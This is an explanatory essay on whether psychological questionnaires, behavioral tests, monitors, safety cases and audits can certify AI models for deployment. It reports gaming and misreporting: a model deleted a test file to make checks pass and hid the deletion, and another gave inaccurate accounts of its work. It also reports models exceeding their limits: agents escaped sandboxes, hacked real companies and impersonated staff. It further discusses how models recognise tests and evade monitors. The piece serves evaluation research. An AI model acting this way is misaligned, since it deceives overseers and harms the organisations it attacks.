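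If a model's average score is stable, the tester would probably get the same score again under the same conditions, but the score may not describe a disposition. Meyer and colleagues, for example, traced most of the differences between models' profiles to a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale.

Models also tend to give answers that make them look good. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models' answers shifted toward the socially desirable end of the scale by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the number of questions grew. People told to make a good impression shift their answers by about half a standard deviation.

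Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested whether consistent answers reflect anything beyond the questionnaire. They gave eight models two questionnaires about values and two about personality. They then calculated how likely each model was to produce each of several possible replies to real questions that people had asked chatbots or advice columns. Earlier research had linked the replies to particular values and traits.

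The two values questionnaires ranked a model's values in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74. For the two personality questionnaires, the average was 0.77. But the correlation between a questionnaire's ranking and the ranking based on likely replies averaged only 0.11 to 0.31, depending on the questionnaire.

The questionnaires may agree so well because it is obvious what their items measure. When Song and colleagues reworded the items to hide this, the models' answers became less consistent. People's scores on the same questionnaires did predict which replies they identified with, so the low figures for models aren't simply due to badly chosen replies. One weakness of the method is that it scores replies written in advance, and a model might have written something else.

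### A coherent profile that predicts little

*The Personality Illusion* examines where consistent profiles come from by comparing six models before and after the training that turns a program for continuing text into a helpful assistant. After this training, the models' Big Five scores varied about 40 percent less, and their traits correlated much as they do in people, with higher scores for conscientiousness accompanying higher scores for self-control.

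The researchers then gave 12 trained models tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a card game, a model was told that good cards earned points and bad ones lost points, and it chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. Another task tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user too readily. The model answered a moral dilemma and was then given the same dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

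About 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction expected from research on people, about what chance would give. The directions also varied between models, so a reversed link found in one model could not be relied on in another. Alibaba's largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82 percent of its links in the expected direction.

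Telling a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score sharply but had little or no consistent effect on its sycophancy. This is compatible with Serapio-García and colleagues' finding that assigned personalities were clear in social media posts, because writing a post in a character's voice is closer to answering a questionnaire than to making a decision.

### A questionnaire written for language models

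Supporters of the measurement view can reply that the Big Five was the wrong thing to measure. Psychologists developed it to describe people, and models may differ from one another in other ways. To test this, Contreras, an independent researcher, wrote 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for.

He gave every item to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each, and looked for groups of items whose scores rose and fell together. He found five, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The groups were very reliable by the usual standards. The same five appeared in each half of the data, and scores on items within a group were closely correlated.

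Contreras wrote 20 ordinary requests that gave the models a chance to show these tendencies, then collected 2,500 replies. A sample of 300 replies was rated by 151 people. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and people's ratings of its replies was 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

The result for guardedness is the most relevant to safety. People agreed fairly well about which models were cautious, but the correlation between their ratings and the models' own answers was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest gaps between the two. Its answers placed it far below the average model in guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average.

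Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance. Models that described themselves as verbose didn't write noticeably longer replies. The ratings were noisy, which limits how high any correlation could be. Contreras estimated the limit at between 0.55 and 0.78, so noise can't explain an average as low as 0.09.

Contreras also had three language models rate the replies. On responsiveness, the tested models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with these automated ratings and at 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference is only suggestive in a sample this small. But many developers use one model to grade another, and a questionnaire checked only that way could look valid when it isn't. Contreras released his questionnaire for research and wrote that nobody should use it to certify a model's safety.

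### Asking about one behavior at a time

Broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that such correlations rarely exceed 0.20. People's stated intentions for a specific situation predict their behavior much better, with an average correlation of about 0.47 in one large review. The researchers therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions toward the exact task that followed, with items such as "I intend to flip cards carefully".

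The researchers tested each model under 54 combinations of temperature, background instructions and other settings. For each model, they checked whether the settings that produced more cautious answers also produced more cautious play. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation across the card game, sycophancy and honesty tasks was 0.40. The correlations for Big Five scores from the same kind of conversation were at most 0.07, which was indistinguishable from zero.

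A model that has just written that it will be careful still has that sentence in its context when it starts to play. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the questions and the task in separate conversations.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (stated confidence) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 |

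For sycophancy, the link disappeared. The models' answers stayed fairly stable, but their behavior changed. The questionnaire had been influencing the behavior it was supposed to predict, because its questions described a way of responding to other people's opinions and models tended to adopt whatever approach they had just read about.

The honesty result held up better, but the task measured whether a model's confidence was well judged, not whether it would lie. The stereotyping result was reversed, in that a model produced more stereotypes under settings where its answers expressed a stronger intention to avoid them. A tester who knew about this reversal could still use the answers to predict behavior, but anyone who took them at face value would be misled.

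Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall between their answers and their behavior when the conversations were separate. For the large Qwen model, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. So testers can't assume a questionnaire that works on one model will work on another. Assigning the models detailed characters made their answers more consistent across conversations but didn't restore the link with behavior.

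### Comparing these figures with human ones

A correlation of 0.40 measures something different from the 0.15 that Van Iddekinge and colleagues found between integrity tests and misconduct in employee records, so the higher figure is not necessarily better.

| Test and behavior | What the correlation compares | r |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity tests and recorded misconduct | Different people | 0.15 |
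| Purpose-built questionnaire and people's ratings of replies (Contreras) | 25 different models | 0.09 |
| Standard questionnaires and likely replies (Song and colleagues) | Different values or traits within one model | 0.11 to 0.31 |
| Specific questions and three tasks, same conversation (Kocielnik and colleagues) | One model under different settings | 0.40 |

An employer choosing between applicants needs to know how they compare with one another. The figure from Contreras is the closest equivalent for language models, and it would help someone choosing between them. The 0.40 figure measures only whether a change in one model's answers goes with a change in its conduct. It could be high even if every model in the study behaved badly.

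The two groups of studies also measured different behaviors. Integrity-test researchers counted theft, absences and rule-breaking over months of real work. None of the model studies followed a model at work, and none measured anything as serious as sabotage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview comes a little closer. It reports that Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies AI welfare, found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted its choices. The model tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks but didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

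These results bear on the first disputed point, whether tests predict behavior well enough. They count against relying on questionnaires, but not against tests that observe behavior directly.

### Twenty hours with a psychiatrist

Anthropic also had an outside psychiatrist assess an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The assessment took about 20 hours, in 30-minute sessions three or four times a week. The sessions were grouped into blocks totaling four to six hours, and each block was one continuous conversation. The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, which encourages patients to say whatever comes to mind and looks for hidden conflicts in what they say.

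The psychiatrist described the model as having a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with a good grasp of reality and high impulse control. The main concerns were aloneness, uncertainty about identity and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. The psychiatrist found no sign of psychosis and no unethical or antisocial behavior, and expected the model to judge its own behavior accurately and to keep working well while suppressing distress about failure.

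The psychiatrist then wrote 475 prompts, most of them emotionally charged, to see how often models responded with psychological defenses such as denial or rationalization. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 2 percent of its responses, compared with 15 percent for Claude Opus 4. Another Claude model scored the responses, so the results could have the same weakness that Contreras found in automated ratings.

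Anthropic ran this welfare assessment to learn whether the model might have experiences or interests that matter morally, not to certify the model. It called the assessment exploratory and said the implications for real-world behavior were hard to predict.

Another part of the same document shows why the findings would be weak evidence for a certificate. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to repair software so that five failing checks would pass, without modifying the files containing the checks. Its repair broke another check, so it deleted the file containing that check, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion.

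Anthropic says the model rarely misbehaves seriously, and one incident during training doesn't refute a judgment about its general character. But the incident is an example of the rationalization that the psychiatrist looked for and seldom found. Therapy sessions and emotional prompts don't put a model under pressure to finish a coding task, so an assessor who wants to know how it behaves under that pressure has to give it such a task.

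Anthropic also asked the model whether it endorsed its constitution, the document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. All 25 responses began with yes. Every response, including one that contained the question "How much can my 'yes' mean?", also mentioned the circularity of asking a model to evaluate a document that had shaped its training.

A model's endorsement of the document Anthropic trained it on may mean very little, because the model might have endorsed a different document just as readily if it had been trained on that one. The same objection applies when a model agrees with a questionnaire item about being honest, since developers train models to describe themselves as honest whether or not the training also makes them honest.

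### Recognizing a test

Watching what a model does avoids the problems of self-report, but the model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The simplest way to measure this is to search the reasoning a model writes before its answer for remarks such as "this looks like a test". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one advanced model because such remarks were too common for the results to be reliable.

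A lack of such remarks is not reassuring either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterward | 12.5% | 45.5% |

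The newer model's unprompted remarks suggest that it recognized fewer tests, but its answers when asked afterward suggest that it could recognize far more. However, asking may itself prompt the model to consider a possibility that played no part in its behavior.

### Comparing internal signals with written answers

Researchers have therefore looked for signs of recognition in the numbers a model computes while it works. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use two altered copies of the model. One turns a set of these numbers into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Anthropic trains the pair to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, on the theory that this requires an informative description.

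Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16 percent of cases showed signs that Claude recognized it was being tested, although it never mentioned a test in its written output. The figure was 26 percent on a standard set of programming problems and below 1 percent in real conversations.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic first removed test scenarios that openly mentioned an evaluation. The model still showed some recognition that it was being tested in 7.6 percent of the remaining turns, usually without saying so, and another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. In a sample of real coding work by Anthropic staff, it showed such recognition in only seven of about 2,700 turns.

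Anthropic found that these descriptions sometimes contain details that are nowhere in the conversation. False claims about a model's reasoning are much harder to catch than these invented details. A second method, which looks for a numerical pattern associated with being tested, agreed only weakly with the descriptions. Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive and tested whether automated auditors could find it. They found it 12 to 15 percent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 percent of the time without them.

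Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models. In each one, they found an internal pattern that distinguished test questions from real conversations better than chance. But the pattern's strength correlated at less than 0.19 with whether the model's answer mentioned a test.

That is weaker evidence of a gap between internal signals and written answers than it seems. At most about 6 percent of any model's answers contained any hint that it recognized a test. If 5 percent do, even a perfect match between signals and answers would give a correlation of only about 0.38. Test questions also differ from ordinary conversations in style and subject, so a pattern that separates them may not show that the model recognized a test.

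Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this problem by creating a model whose recognition of tests they could check. They trained a Qwen model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognized a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict when the sign would appear, using three families of tools for reading the model's internal numbers, but none could do so reliably.

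The researchers consider this an easy case, because the model relied on obvious clues. But the model used the sign mainly for exam-style questions. It marked nearly all the questions in one multiple-choice exam, about 5 percent of requests in a safety test that asks for harmful help, and about 15 percent of real conversations. The tools might do better or worse at detecting when a model recognizes a staged temptation. The researchers didn't test natural language autoencoders, which may work better.

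This evidence is directly relevant to the dispute over whether examiners can keep detecting concealment. Testers have found internal signals that a model recognized it was being tested when it didn't mention this in its written answers, but they have no reliable way of knowing how much these signals miss.

### The effect on conduct

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the test becomes less predictive only if the model changes its behavior as a result. Job applicants always know they are being tested, and their scores still predict a little of their later conduct.

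In an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic weakened the internal signals associated with being tested to see whether the model's behavior would change. Misbehavior increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and attempts to preserve itself changed little. Even with the signals weakened, the model misbehaved less than two unmodified earlier Claude models.

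Other studies found effects of different sizes. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes in open models and found at most small effects on their answers. Abdelnabi and Salem found that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. A tester therefore can't apply a standard correction to a model's results.

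The error in the measured rate of misbehavior also depends on the share of tests a model recognizes. Suppose it would misbehave in 5 percent of situations but never does when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 26 percent of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 3.7 percent, which is fairly close to the true rate. If it recognizes 95 percent of them, they will measure 0.25 percent.

Claude Mythos Preview was especially likely to recognize that it was being tested, without saying so, when a scenario involved being shut down, having a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes setting, or discovering wrongdoing. These situations are among the most important for deciding what access to give a model. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's scores in these scenarios and in others, but that comparison can't show how the model would have behaved if it had believed the scenarios were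 real.

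## What would a certificate for an AI system have to show?

A certificate would have to show that one version of a model, with particular instructions and tools, very rarely does serious harm in the work it is about to do. At least one leading developer, OpenAI, admits that it can't show this yet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it writes that while a model is still in development, it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", where alignment means getting a model to act as people intend. OpenAI therefore depends heavily on restricting what such models can access.

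### Models and people as candidates

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, take four traits of a trustworthy person from earlier research: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think the last three apply reasonably well to AI systems, but find it less clear what benign intentions would mean for a model. A certificate could avoid that problem by describing only what the model does.

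A model has an advantage over a person in consistency, because a developer can test one copy and deploy identical ones. The developer can also replay past events. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with new monitors running, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

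Nobody can rerun Robert Hanssen's career to test whether a new audit would have caught him, but developers can replay an AI incident against new monitoring. However, OpenAI expanded its monitoring after it knew about the July incident, so the replay of that incident is weak evidence about whether the monitoring would catch a different kind of attack.

Developers can also watch a model more closely than any employer could watch a person. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes programs that check a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. If they find something suspicious, automated investigators read the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A cleared officer could object to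 such surveillance or resign over it. A model has no legal right to privacy, although the customers whose files it handles do.

An investigator can look at twenty years of a person's debts, jobs and arrests, but a new model has existed for only a few months, mostly in training. It also has no career or freedom to lose. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves, but nobody knows whether that prospect deters misconduct or only encourages models to hide it.

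Identical copies are a disadvantage too, because they share every flaw. The two-person rule helps protect nuclear weapons because two officers paired at random are rarely both unsafe. But if there is a 3 percent chance that a model has some dangerous flaw, there is also a 3 percent chance that both copies in a pair have it, so the second copy adds little protection. Agents can also do worse than fail to check one another. More than 1,000 of them coordinated the Hugging Face attack on a secret message board, according to Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*.

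### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a model fails in a share p of its runs, where a failure might be an attempt to sabotage the user's work. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails each test independently with probability p, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n passes, testers set this chance equal to 5 percent and solve for p. The answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

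| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A police officer who has worked 250 days a year for 12 years without an incident also has 3,000 clean trials. By the same rule, that record is consistent with a rate as high as one bad day in 1,000, or about one every four years. The model could do as much harm per trial as that officer and still be far more dangerous, because it completes hundreds of careers' worth of trials in a day.

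The 95 percent means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, about 95 percent of such tests would find at least one failure. To work out the chance that this particular model is safe, testers would also need to know how common the flaw is among models, which nobody knows.

Running three million trials is feasible when each is a short question, but much harder when each is a coding job that takes hours. The developer also has to repeat the trials for every new version.

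A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. If the developer then retrains the model and repeats the same trials, a result with no failures is weaker evidence than it would have been the first time, because the training may have taught the model to handle those trials and little else.

### Why the bound may not hold

The rule of three requires independent trials. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario. The testers then have only 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 1 in 10.

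The trials also have to resemble the real work. If 1 percent of real tasks can't be finished without breaking a rule, and the trials include none of those tasks, a model that handles a million tasks a day could pass every trial and then break a rule 10,000 times a day.

A model that recognizes its tests weakens the bound in a similar way. If it recognizes 90 percent of the trials and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 of the 3,000 provide evidence about how it behaves in real use, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. If it recognizes all of them, a clean record sets no limit on how often it would misbehave in real use. To make this correction, testers need to know what share of the trials the model recognized, which they can't yet measure reliably.

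Unrealistic tests can also make a model look worse than it is. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Tests AI Controls on One Million Agent Tasks* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of simulations, and that the rate fell close to zero as the simulations became more realistic. The less realistic simulations may have exaggerated the problem. But if making them more realistic also removed some of the incentive to misbehave, the lower rate would understate the risk.

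Records of real work avoid some of these difficulties. Google DeepMind has built a system that checks its coding agents' work and sends anything suspicious to human reviewers. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) report on a million of these agents' tasks. Most of the flagged events did not come from hostile intent. Often the agent had misunderstood the task or been too eager to achieve the user's goal.

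If a monitor like this found no cases of some failure in a million real tasks, the upper bound on the failure's rate would be about 3 in a million, provided the monitor caught every case. If it caught only half, the bound would double. Google measures the share of misbehavior that its monitors catch, but a developer can calculate that share only from misbehavior it already knows about, including cases it staged itself.

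The finding about overeagerness affects what a certificate should measure, because an agent that deletes a customer's data while trying too hard to finish a job might show no sign of the disorder or dishonesty that tests for people are designed to detect. But Google's explanation may not cover every case, because its monitors currently rely on a model's written reasoning. Shah and Flynn warn that this won't be enough once models learn to hide their reasoning.

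### The model that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model's accounts of what it had done were sometimes inaccurate. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking with the user.

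Developers want a model to keep going when a task gets difficult, but a more persistent model may be more likely to go beyond what the user allowed. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against this risk. Employers who select people for determination, as special forces do, may have the same problem.

The decision is good evidence that behavioral tests can find a problem before release, and that a company will sometimes act on the result even when that means losing a product. It doesn't show how many problems the tests miss. The nuclear reliability programs' removal figures have the same limitation.

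OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra, which in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out an unauthorized supply-chain attack. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Less than a month after the release, the successor did worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own tests. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even when both come from the same developer. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base as the one it withheld. Each of those models would need testing from the beginning.

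### Tests that reached real companies

Anthropic's and Google's agents, like OpenAI's, attacked real organizations during tests in 2026. Anthropic admitted in July that its Claude models had hacked into three organizations during tests of their hacking ability, after a misunderstanding gave them access to the internet. Gemini agents got into three real companies in tests run by the firm Irregular, which had invented companies with names that matched real ones. Google told Business Today that the model stopped in all three cases.

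It isn't clear what psychological assessment, if any, these models had passed beforehand, so the breaches can't count as failures of one. Testers usually worry that a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested, but the breaches suggest they should also worry that a model may attack a real company because it wrongly believes it is in a test and thinks nothing is at stake. Someone certifying a model would want to know what it does when it can't tell whether it is being tested.

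Instructions matter as well. In October the company Trajectory Labs gave agents the impossible task of finding the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the agents tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization, and pretended to be its employees. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not confirmed this.

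If that is right, Gemini agents stopped in one set of tests and persisted in another. The version, the task and the instructions may all have differed, so nobody can say which mattered. But a certificate based on Irregular's tests would have been a poor guide to what Trajectory Labs saw. A useful certificate would have to name the instructions and tools it covers, and lapse when they change.

### Safety cases

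A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where a failure can kill people. A safety case suits AI systems better than a test score does, because the developer must state the setting and explain why the evidence is relevant to it.

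A developer might argue that its model will attempt something harmful in at most one run in 1,000, that monitors will miss at most one in 10 of those attempts, and that other barriers will let through at most one in 100 of the missed attempts. Multiplying these rates gives at most one harmful outcome in a million runs. Psychological evidence could support only the first of these claims. The multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a model capable enough to fool a monitor may also be good at getting past other barriers.

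OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on September 29, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. They don't cover use by OpenAI's staff or customers, so meeting them wouldn't certify a model for a job. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

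The guidelines rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring. None of the measures that The Indian Express describes is a psychological assessment, but two address concealment. Developers should track how often a model recognizes tests and set a level at which they stop. They should also keep the programs that grade a model's work from seeing its step-by-step reasoning, because training could otherwise reward the model for writing reasoning that looks good. Letting a pilot talk to a counselor who doesn't report to the airline works on a similar principle.

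By November OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release. The company relies more on sandboxes (sealed environments for running a model) in the early stages and more on alignment later, when the model has wider access. Good evidence about a model's dispositions is therefore most valuable just before release.

Monitoring can catch what network restrictions miss, but as with alerts about cleared staff, fast detection is only useful if someone acts on it. On September 20, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and used a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. In August the company had said that its teams should pause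 an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes.

### Auditors and laws

The main public commitments concern developers' safeguards more than the character of their models. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agreed to have an independent auditor or evaluator check whether its controls and monitoring work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord does not set up a common auditor or prescribe one testing method. A company could therefore include a psychological assessment or leave it out.

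OpenAI has since given four outside groups access to some of its internal systems, as ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training.

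Apollo's task is closest to what an integrity test tries to do for job applicants. But Apollo's researchers will work from the models themselves, training data and records of flagged behavior rather than questionnaires.

Critics say the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its researchers have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Von Arx's concern is serious because colleagues at the Bangor submarine base and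 at Malmstrom knew what the official checks had missed.

State laws are more binding than the accord. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on some of the bills, summarizes four measures from 2026.

| Measure | What it does |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year and to report on new or modified models before deploying them |
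| California SB 813 | Asks a state agency to convene groups that will set standards for auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from auditing AI |
| Virginia HB 797 | Directs a state commission to study how to license auditors and recommend legislation |

The summary mentions no psychological assessment in any of them. California's working groups could still add one to their standards. The auditors' job is to verify that a company follows the law and its own safety procedures, not to vouch for a model. Military inspectors had a similar job checking the reliability program's records, and units responded by perfecting the paperwork.

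Annual audits are also infrequent compared with model releases. OpenAI planned to replace GPT-6 Astra after about a month, and at that rate a dozen versions could appear between audits. Illinois's reports on new models partly fill that gap, but the developer writes them.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, argues that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools to back them up. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) raises the question of whether Congress will require companies to fix a model that fails. That matters because an organization can ignore failing results, as the Alameda County sheriff's office did when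 it hired the deputies despite having their failing grades.

OpenAI made a broader proposal around the beginning of December. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

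Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, even an accurate finding that a model has good intentions would not be enough to certify it.
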